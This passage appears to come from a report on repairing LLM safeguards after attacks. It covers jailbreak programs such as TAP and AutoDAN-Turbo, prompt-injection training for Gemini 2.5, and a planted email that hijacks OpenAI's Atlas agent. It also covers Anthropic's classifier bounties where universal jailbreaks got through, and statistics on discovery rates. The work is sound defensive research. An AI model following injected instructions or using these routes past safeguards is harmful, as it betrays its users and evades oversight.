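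These percentages don't transfer to a company's classifier, because they come from amateurs who rewrote instructions for models such as GPT-3.5, without generating variants or retraining. The estimates also rest on at most 203 breaches, because only those had enough attacks before and after the change. But a repair to a classifier very likely also helps less against attacks that differ more from the original, and generating variants is a way to slow that decline.

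### Adding rules during an attack

A team can try to save time by writing rules instead of retraining a model. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) automated this for agents. After each run of the agent on a task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule about what to check and how to respond, and files it in a library under any broader rule that covers it. For each new task, the system adds the three most relevant rules, and the broader rules above them, to the agent's instructions.

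In Le and colleagues' tests, the library started empty and grew during the attacks. Two attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, could query the defended agent and revise their jailbreaks in response. The attack success rates below are shares of episodes. The middle column gives the lowest rate among four other defences tested.

| Model and attack program | No defence | Best other defence | Growing library |
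|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

This goes further than the 2024 experiment because the attacker could respond to the repairs. The library had the lowest rate in every row. Its lead was large on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the easiest of the three models to attack, and mostly small on the other two. Its leads of 1.6 and 1.8 points in two of those rows could well be chance.

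Both attack programs are general-purpose, though, and neither was built to defeat a growing rule library. A more determined attacker might look for harmful actions that the judge considers harmless, because the system writes no rules about those. The judge in these experiments was the same model as the agent, called separately, so the two may well miss the same harmful actions. A team that derives its rules from attacks also has to protect the rule library itself, since Le and colleagues cite work in which attackers corrupted an agent by planting false experiences in its memory.

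DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 89.7% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo with or without the library. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, another benchmark for agents, its score fell from 67.3% to 63.1% with the library.

### Training Gemini 2.5 on its developers' attacks

A developer can also repair a defence before any outsider attacks it. Shi and colleagues used their own attack programs to train Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection.

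1. They generated conversations with many different tools, histories and kinds of private information, so that the model wouldn't learn to resist injections in only one setting.
2. They used TAP, Beam Search and Actor Critic to find injections that worked. A fourth program took these as starting points and produced many thousands more.
3. They produced the answers that the model should have given. To do this, they added the Warning, one of their most effective defences, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A classifier then removed any that still followed the injection instead of the user's request.

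The training taught the model to give these answers without the Warning. The model had produced the answers itself, so they stayed close to its usual style, which reduced the risk of damaging its other abilities. Google DeepMind also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which didn't require the prepared answers.

The success rate of old injections fell sharply, but as noted earlier, that result was misleading. The three programs developed new injections against each model, and the table shows the share of simulated conversations in which the best injection extracted a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

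| Tool and attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the training reduced the attack success rate by an average of about 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the most effective program. Judged by that program, the training roughly halved the success rate for the email tool and hardly changed it for the calendar. The successful calendar attack didn't take more queries after the training either. TAP found its best injection against Gemini 2.5 in 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0, although a single run against each doesn't show that the new model is easier to attack.

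The training helped most against Beam Search, whose injections contain meaningless tokens, and least against programs that write ordinary sentences. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability offset some of the benefit against those programs, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's better. The two models also differ in ways other than the training, so the training itself may have helped more or less than the difference between their results in the table.

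Combining the repairs worked better than using either alone. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the Warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Most of the protection evidently came from the Warning, which may not work as well in more complicated tasks.

Shi and colleagues cite the model's score on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, as evidence that the training hadn't harmed the model in general. The score matched those of other leading models, which makes a serious loss of quality unlikely, but the votes don't measure how often an agent ignores a legitimate instruction in a document or an email.

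### Searching again after each repair

The prepared answers and injections for Gemini 2.5 form a fixed set. A developer who trains once on such a set, called D here, chooses the model's parameters θ to make the total harm from those attacks as small as possible:

minimise over θ: the sum of L(θ, a) for all attacks a in D,

where L(θ, a) is the harm that attack a does to the model with parameters θ. The model can achieve a low total and still be vulnerable to a slightly different attack, because nothing outside D affects the sum.

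The alternative is to search for new attacks after each round of training and train on whatever now works. The ideal version of this is

minimise over θ: the largest L(θ, a) for any attack a in S,

where S contains every attack that the search could find. The attacks change as the model changes, so it doesn't help the model to resist only the ones from last month. In practice no search finds the worst attack in S every time, and the developer has to pay for a new search in each round.

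OpenAI's repair loop for its Atlas browser agent follows this second pattern and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. Soon after Atlas launched in October 2025, users posted prompt injections that worked, as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns. In December, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker had found a new class of injection and that all Atlas users already had a model trained against it.

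In OpenAI's example of a discovered attack, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says its automated attacker can direct an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

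OpenAI's account is good evidence that self-attack can find weaknesses before outsiders report them. It doesn't show how much safer the agent became, because it gives no attack success rate before or after the repair and no false refusal rate. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and reports a warning from Brave, a rival browser company, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks.

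Even an excellent search inside the training loop protects only against the kinds of attack in S. The developer sets these by choosing what the attacking program can write, which tools and files it can reach, how many steps it can take, and what counts as success. A program that writes only text can't find an injection hidden in an image. One rewarded for a single forbidden action isn't trained to find a series of innocent-looking actions that add up to a theft. The program may also settle on one kind of attack that works and stop trying others, as Hu and colleagues found with an attacker trained on its own successes.

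Shi and colleagues tested mostly text, single-turn attacks, and attempts to trigger one extra action, and they used the same three attack programs for training and evaluation. They write that the training may also protect against other attacks, but that they can't say how much. To find out, a developer needs to have the defence tested by people or programs that played no part in the training.

### How much harm happens before the repair?

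A repair based on a real attack comes after somebody has already used it. The expected harm in the meantime is

harm before repair = successful attacks per hour × harm per success × delay in hours.

Suppose customers find a way to make a shop's chatbot give out $10 vouchers, and they get 30 vouchers an hour. If the repair takes three hours, about the median in Tensor Trust, the shop loses 30 × $10 × 3 = $900. If it takes a week, the shop loses $50,400. A fast repair is clearly worth paying for here, and a shop could reasonably accept the $900 loss.

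The quality of the repair can matter more than the last few hours of delay. If attackers keep trying at the same rate for 30 days after a repair that removes 93.6% of successes, the remaining 6.4% cost

30 × 24 × 30 × 0.064 × $10 ≈ $13,800.

With a repair that removes 99.6%, the loss would be about $860. A team that releases the weaker repair to save an hour saves $300 but may lose nearly $13,000. It can also release the weaker repair immediately and replace it with a better one the next day.

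The simple formula also assumes a constant rate, but successful attacks often spread. When an attack beat a player in Tensor Trust, the victim used it against somebody else within a week 10% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating but hadn't reached them. Of the reuse in the first two weeks, 81% happened within a day. The game permitted and rewarded attacking, so victims using ordinary products will surely reuse attacks less, but jailbreaks also spread through forums. If successes double every two hours, an eight-hour delay allows 15 times as many as a two-hour delay, instead of four times as many. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools should describe an attack's technique to its victim without showing the full text, which might make copying harder while still allowing a repair.

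A more basic problem is that the formula gives zero harm for zero delay. A team that learns of an attack because it succeeded can't achieve that, however quickly it works. If the team detects each success with probability p, independently of the others, it will detect the first one after an average of 1/p successes. With r successes per hour, harm h per success, and d hours from detection to repair, the expected harm is

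h × (1/p + r × d).

Faster repair reduces only the second term. These invented cases show how much that matters, with a repair three hours after detection:

| Attack | Harm per success | Successes per hour | Share detected | Harm by the time of detection | Further harm before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher fraud | $10 | 30 | 20% | $50 | $900 |
| Theft of a company mailbox | $20,000 | 0.5 | 50% | $40,000 | $30,000 |
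| Effective help with a mass-casualty weapon | $1 billion | 0.001 | 100% | $1 billion | $3 million |

For voucher fraud, almost all the harm comes after detection, so fast repair is nearly enough by itself. For the mailbox, instant repair would prevent $30,000 of the $70,000, and detecting every theft would prevent another $20,000. For the weapon, repairing in three minutes instead of three hours would change the total by less than 1%, even on the generous assumption that the team notices every success.

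Whether the weapon case is like this depends on what counts as a success. Peng and colleagues point out that some misuse requires a long series of exchanges with the model. If a novice needed 40 answers spread over two weeks, a repair on the first day would interrupt the project before it did much damage. People may also try a jailbreak on mild requests before using it for anything dangerous, which gives the team some warning. But someone with a universal jailbreak might get all 40 answers in an afternoon and keep them. If even one such afternoon is unacceptable, the team has to make the repair before the first real attack, and can base it only on attacks that it or its invited testers have made.

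## What happened when one deployed safeguard was attacked and rebuilt over several rounds?

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to prevent help with mass-casualty weapons. A repair made after the first real attack may come too late, so the company paid people to attack the safeguard, rebuilt it, and paid them to attack it again. The results, published between January 2025 and January 2026, cover several versions of the safeguard, which lets us check how much each round of testing established.

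### From written rules to training data

The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. The version for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write both permitted and forbidden requests and answer them. To get more examples, they translated and paraphrased these and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known attack techniques and had it write new attacks, so the classifiers' training data already included many attacks the team had generated itself.

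To keep false refusals down, the team added harmless requests written by contractors. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate fresh examples, which is much faster than collecting them by hand.

### The first bounty

Anthropic ran the first bounty through HackerOne, a platform for such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, professional testers and newcomers, and about 183 were active over two months. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

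An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an average unrestricted answer on that question's checklist of key information. Testers could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unrestricted answer, no report passed on more than five, and no tester passed on more than six even when the researchers combined all of their reports.

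The number of questions matters because making a weapon takes many steps. If there were ten independent steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, they would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). Sharma and colleagues use a more elaborate model of this kind, taking the 60% from their most successful tester, and present it only as an illustration. Its weakness is that it assumes the steps are independent, when a universal jailbreak gets past the safeguard at every step.

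The result also depends on the choice of questions. Only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included one to the easiest. If all ten questions had been as easy as the easiest one, somebody might well have succeeded on all of them. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs calibrated against the testers' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high.

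### A rebuilt version and a week in public

The prototype refused far too much ordinary traffic to be practical. The team rebuilt it with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. They then tested the new version on attacks they already had or could generate. Fewer than 5% of the held-out attempts succeeded, and no single way of transforming the text got all ten questions answered.

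The team also replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts. About 16% succeeded against a chatbot without safety training, and 0.5% against the same company's safety-trained chatbot with the prototype's two classifiers. Even fewer succeeded against classifiers built by the new method for the same range of weapons, which refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be fully representative, because the bounty hunters had not been attacking the new classifiers.

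In February 2025, Anthropic put a chatbot guarded by the classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline. It had announced prizes on the third day and paid the four winners $55,000.

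The fixed tests had given little warning of this, because the participants could keep adjusting their attempts until one worked on every question. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the week, though it could have repaired them in a real product. Participants could also see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26% of all results.

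The count of universal jailbreaks doesn't establish that the prototype's much higher refusal rate made it stronger. At a rate of one per 3,700 hours, the first bounty's 4,720 hours would have produced 1.3 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 28% chance of none. Chance is a less likely explanation for why four people got through every question in the demonstration and nobody did in the bounty, since the same calculation gives a 0.6% probability of that bounty result. However, the questions and the feedback also differed.

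### Four systems under attack

Further testing of the two-classifier design revealed two classes of weakness, both of which arose because each classifier saw only part of the conversation. The attacks also made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still found the attacks worrying, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could develop versions that reduce the chatbot's abilities less.

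They replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the question and then reads the answer together with the question as the chatbot writes. This recognised the new attacks better but took 50% more compute to run. The next version put a classifier that uses less compute in front, which sends suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate one. The first classifier can be overcautious because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

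The production system uses a linear probe for this first check. A probe is a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

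In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got passing answers to at least six of eight questions. Computing use is relative to the two-classifier system, which is set at 100.

| System | Chatbot guarded | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Time to discovery | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 27 hours on average for the four universal jailbreaks | 100 | 0.073% |
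| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 100 hours for the one universal jailbreak | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 33 hours on average | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 30 hours | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute, as the production system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

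Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase of about 19 refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of queries the classifiers flagged in a month-long trial on production traffic. The 0.073% for the two-classifier system is a fairer baseline.

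### Counting weaknesses and timing them

The vulnerability discovery rate adjusts for how much testing each system received. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from testers whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for something else. The rate treats an attack that got six questions answered the same as one that got all eight answered. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreaks by severity, which could help correct this.

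Time to discovery is harder to interpret because it includes only the hours that successful testers reported for their attacks. The one successful attack on the production system took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736. Someone deciding whether to commission another round of testing should budget from the larger figure.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum time to discovery, which is partly because it had only one successful attack. Suppose successful attacks took 30 hours on average against every system, with the wide spread typical of waiting times. The fastest of 13 attacks would then take 2.3 hours on average (30/13), while a single attack would take 30. The system with more successful attacks would look much easier to break even if each attack had been equally hard. The researchers prefer the discovery rate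 because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

### Is the production system really the hardest to break?

The discovery rate fell from 0.019 per thousand queries for the two-classifier system to 0.005 for the production system. With so few serious weaknesses found, chance could explain some or all of the drop. If these weaknesses turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and we can calculate an exact 95% interval for each system's true rate. The interval contains every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower.

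| System | Serious weaknesses per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, and the one for the production system includes nearly the whole range of the two-classifier system. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it helps to test the difference directly. At the two-classifier system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of

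198 × 13 / 695 ≈ 3.7

finds. The chance of seeing one or none is then

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%.

This calculation treats the rate of the two-classifier system as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate raises the probability to about 15%. The production system may well be better, but its bounty results alone don't show this convincingly. If testers had made about 254,000 queries and found only one serious weakness, the first calculation would have given a probability just under 5%. Reaching that many queries at the same pace would have taken roughly 500 more hours.

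There is somewhat better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. The three systems that do so had a combined eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, or 0.008 per thousand. If their true rate were the same as the two-classifier system's, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur about 4.5% of the time.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because queries aren't independent. Testers submitted more than 100 queries an hour to the production system, and a tester may use thousands of them to refine one idea. If one idea produces several successful attacks, 13 finds contain less information than 13 independent discoveries.

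The bounty also changed between the second and third rows of the table. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. They raised the maximum payment to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal attacks and reduced them for narrower ones. The practice material probably helped testers, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. The lower rewards for narrow attacks probably had the opposite effect, since an attack that answers six questions still counts as a serious weakness but now earns less.

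We can avoid this problem by comparing only systems tested under the same rules. If the exchange classifier had the same underlying rate of weaknesses as the two-classifier system, testers would still have found two or fewer about 21% of the time. If the production system had the same rate as the two-stage system, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time, so that comparison gives almost no reason to think the production system is more robust.

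The guarded chatbot also changed, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the classifiers had provided most of the protection in earlier tests. The chatbot matters more in the production system because the probe uses the chatbot's internal activity.

### Experts outside the bounty

No bounty hunter found a single attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unrestricted model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it. This took substantial effort and automated tools.

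The bounty was useful because it found five serious weaknesses. But a universal jailbreak could still have existed even though participants found none in 569,000 queries, since that result depended on their skills, their tools and the prizes on offer. The Poisson intervals are limited in the same way, because they account for luck among similar testers but don't predict what a more skilled group would find.

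In testing of the production system, no bounty hunter got all eight questions answered even at half the detail of an unrestricted answer. This is a stronger result than the two-stage system's, but it rests on about a third as many queries. If a larger search missed universal jailbreaks in the previous version, this one could easily have missed them too. Cunningham and colleagues claim only that nobody found one in this testing.

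### Stored attacks for choosing, new attacks for judging

Running a bounty for every design idea would be very slow, so Cunningham and colleagues compared designs on the roughly 7,000 stored exchanges that they had held out of training. They varied how they trained the probe, how many of the chatbot's layers it used, and which classifiers they combined. To make the comparison fair, they set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

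The best probe used all the layers and let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because their mistakes were more independent. On the stored attacks, a two-stage combination could beat the separate classifier with about a hundredth of the computation.

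These results were good grounds for choosing the design, but they are less reliable for estimating how well it resists new attacks. The researchers used the stored test set both to tune the weights of the combined classifiers and to compare many designs. The testers had also probably written most of the attacks against classifiers without probes, so replaying those attacks could not show how quickly people would learn to get past a probe. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the scoring may understate the attack success rate, because they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even if harmful text had already reached the user.

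The bounty on the production system addressed these problems by having people attack the finished design. This improved on the first paper, in which people attacked only the impractical prototype and the deployable version was evaluated only on fixed tests. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human testing alongside automated tests, because a team that relies only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases.

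### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document about testing that OpenAI published with the model, also reports results on a static set of jailbreaks separately from results from adaptive attackers. Both tests used the model alone, without the classifiers that guard the product.

Attack programs wrote the static test set to beat earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, refused 10% of the prompts about severe biological harm and 59% of those about hacking, while Astra refused 98% and 92%. OpenAI acknowledges that older models should score low on attacks designed against them. The comparison therefore exaggerates Astra's advantage. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes Astra's own scores more credible.

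In the adaptive test, attackers hold a conversation with the model and change their approach after each answer. They get n attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them, which makes this much harder than a test of single attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite different from those in its training.

The number of attempts matters for prompt injection too. Astra resisted 99.79% of injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, measured per query. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. On 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's contests, Astra's estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The contest attacks therefore seem to have been harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's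 own.

OpenAI then tested the model together with its safeguards in three ways. It replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them, and ran automated searches for new techniques. In cybersecurity, neither the known jailbreaks nor the variations led to a successful exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. These results aren't fully comparable, because getting help with an exploit is easier than producing a working one. Still, a team that had stopped after the replays and variations would have missed these weaknesses.

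One part of the searches used about 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time just to run the model under attack. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't see. Four outside companies learned which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock forbidden help and leave the model capable enough to provide it.

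Stronger safeguards also meant more refusals for ordinary users. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests, up from 1%.

### How long do government experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They found one for every system they tested. For questions about biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

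But the two times measure different kinds of work. The experts broke the older model by finding and applying an attack that was already public, which is essentially a replay. For the newer model they had to develop a new attack, so the roughly fortyfold increase doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder. Some of the increase may only mean that the newer model's developer had blocked the public attacks, which any developer can check by replaying them before release.

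Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, calls the time to a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. In one of his examples, the team took about five hours to break a model's safeguards on biological misuse but about ten minutes to break those on other harmful requests. Developers concentrate their defences on a few dangers, so the time for one kind of request doesn't describe the whole model. Anthropic's discovery rates likewise apply only to the kinds of weapons its bounty covered.

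We also can't directly compare the institute's seven hours with the 30 hours of Anthropic's bounty hunter. In its collaboration with the institute, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off individual safeguards so the testers could attack the others separately. An expert with this help should need less time than an equally skilled bounty hunter.

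More recent reports suggest that strong safeguards still take hours rather than months to break. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Getting such tips may be easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so this result doesn't necessarily mean safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour test. The Star also describes another attack, in which the team used a custom program to send thousands of prompts to a model.

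In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a poorer measure of a safeguard's strength, because experts can build one program that attacks many systems. To compare such attacks, testers would also have to report how many queries and how much compute each jailbreak took.

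## How should a team divide its hours?

Software engineers argued over a similar choice long before language models existed. A tester can look for bugs by trying the inputs that seem most likely to cause trouble, or by running the program on the kind of inputs customers will give it. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call the first method debug testing and the second operational testing. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, they worked out when each method leaves the program more reliable.

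Their model groups a program's failures into regions, where a region is a set of inputs that one fix would repair. Region i has two rates. The chance that an ordinary use of the program lands in it is qᵢ, and the chance that one debug test lands in it is dᵢ. If the tester notices every failure and every fix works, the average probability of a failure in ordinary use after T tests is

debug testing: the sum of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T over all regions,

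operational testing: the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T over all regions.

Debug testing is therefore better if it finds each region more easily than ordinary use does. If it finds some regions more easily and others less easily, the better choice depends on details such as how many tests the team can run.

In one of their examples, a program has 20 failure regions. One causes a failure in every 1,000 uses, and each of the other 19 causes one in every 10,000. The debug testers are good at finding the large region and very bad at finding the small ones. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves a failure probability of 0.00226 and operational testing leaves 0.00250. The two methods are equal at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, operational testing is down to 0.0007, while debug testing still leaves 0.0019 because the debug testers fixed the large region early and then found almost none of the small ones.

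The number of bugs found can also be a poor measure of progress. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, one region causes a failure once in 100 uses and five smaller regions each cause one once in 1,000. Reducing the total failure probability from 0.015 to 0.01 requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones. With six tests, a debug tester who has a 50% chance of finding each small region and a 1% chance of finding the large one finds at least one bug 97% of the time, compared with 9% for an operational tester. But the debug tester reaches the target 4% of the time, compared with 6% for the operational tester. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case, in which testers keep finding and fixing bugs that hardly matter, the "debugger's nightmare".

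Operational testing almost never triggers failures that are very rare in use, so a team can hope to remove them only through debug testing, although debug testing cannot show that they are gone.

### When the user wants the failure

Self-attack resembles debug testing, and replay resembles operational testing because its inputs come from real use. But attackers who find one route closed try another, so fixing one region of a safeguard can raise the other qᵢ. In an ordinary program, the other qᵢ stay the same after a fix because customers don't look for bugs.

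*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) gives an example from payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals began using cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast.

Suppose ten weaknesses each account for a tenth of the successful attacks on a safeguard, and the team fixes nine. Failures would fall by 90% if people hit these weaknesses by accident, but might hardly fall at all if attackers can all learn about the tenth. Past attacks were collected while the other nine weaknesses were still open, so they don't show how often attackers would use the tenth after the fixes.

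The 1998 model also treats all failures as equally serious. A team can apply it separately to each level of severity, and a team that guards a language model has to do so. For each class of weakness, the team needs to estimate the harm attackers would do through it if the team did no more work, including harm from attackers who switch to it after easier routes have closed.

### The next hour

The team should spend its next hour on the work that prevents the most expected harm. To turn this into a calculation, note that (1 − d)^T is very close to e^(−dT) when d is small. With x hours of self-attack and y hours of collecting and replaying real attacks, the expected loss is then roughly

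the sum over weakness classes of (initial loss) × exp(−ax − by).

Here a is the share of a class's remaining loss that an hour of self-attack removes, and b is the share that an hour of collection and replay removes. Each hour includes time for repairs. Because each hour removes a share of what is left, it removes less loss than the one before.

Take an invented team with 200 hours and two classes of attack:

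| Class | Initial loss | a (self-attack) | b (replay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common attacks | 60 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Novel attacks | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The first hour of replay prevents a loss of 0.03 × 60 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.9. The first hour of self-attack prevents 0.005 × 60 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.3. The team should therefore start with replay, even though novel attacks account for most of the expected loss. After about 18 hours, replay has reduced the common attacks so much that another hour of either kind of work is equally valuable. From then on, the team should spend nearly six hours on self-attack for each hour of replay. A team with only 15 hours would spend all of them on replay.

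To find the best split of the full 200 hours, substitute y = 200 − x and look for the point where moving an hour either way changes nothing:

1.5 × exp(−6 + 0.025x) = 0.9 × exp(−0.2 − 0.009x),

x = (5.8 + ln 0.6) / 0.034 ≈ 156.

| Self-attack, hours | Replay, hours | Common loss left | Novel loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.8 | 33.3 | 35.1 |
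| 156 | 44 | 7.3 | 20.1 | 27.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 22.1 | 13.5 | 35.6 |

Replay alone removes 99.8% of the loss from common attacks but only 49% of the total loss. If the replay score tracks the loss from common attacks, this plan will look nearly perfect. The best plan leaves 12% of the common loss, so its replay score would look far worse, although its total loss is a third of that from replay alone. A manager who judged the team by its replay score would choose the wrong plan.

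The exact split matters less than avoiding the extremes. The loss stays below 30 with anywhere from 130 to 180 hours of self-attack. The initial losses matter more than the exact split. If the initial novel loss is 10 instead of 100, the best split moves to about 88 hours of self-attack and 112 of replay. Each halving of the initial novel loss shifts about 20 hours to replay, as long as both kinds of work still get some time.

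A team that considers novel losses of 10 and 100 equally likely can plan for the average, 55. The loss in this model is proportional to its starting value, so the plan that is best for a novel loss of 55 is also best on average. Under that plan, the team does about 138 hours of self-attack.

No published study appears to have measured a and b for a language-model safeguard, and they will differ between products, so there is no established percentage to copy. A team can make rough estimates of them by logging the hours spent on each kind of work, the distinct weaknesses found and closed, and how harmful each weakness would have been. The overlap between the weaknesses the team finds and those outsiders find also gives a rough minimum for how many remain. After every 20 hours or so, the team can compare what the two kinds of work achieved and adjust the split.

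The formula also leaves out some of the benefit of combining the two kinds of work. Real attacks give testers ideas, and attacking its own safeguard shows a team which stored attacks to vary. If a team did only one of them, its productivity per hour would probably fall faster than the formula predicts.

### Which stored attacks should the team run first?

As a collection of attacks grows, running every attack against every version of a safeguard takes more time and compute. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests ways of choosing which attacks to run first. It uses a fixed library of 30 published jailbreak methods and allows up to five attempts on each harmful request, stopping at the first success. Its attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked.

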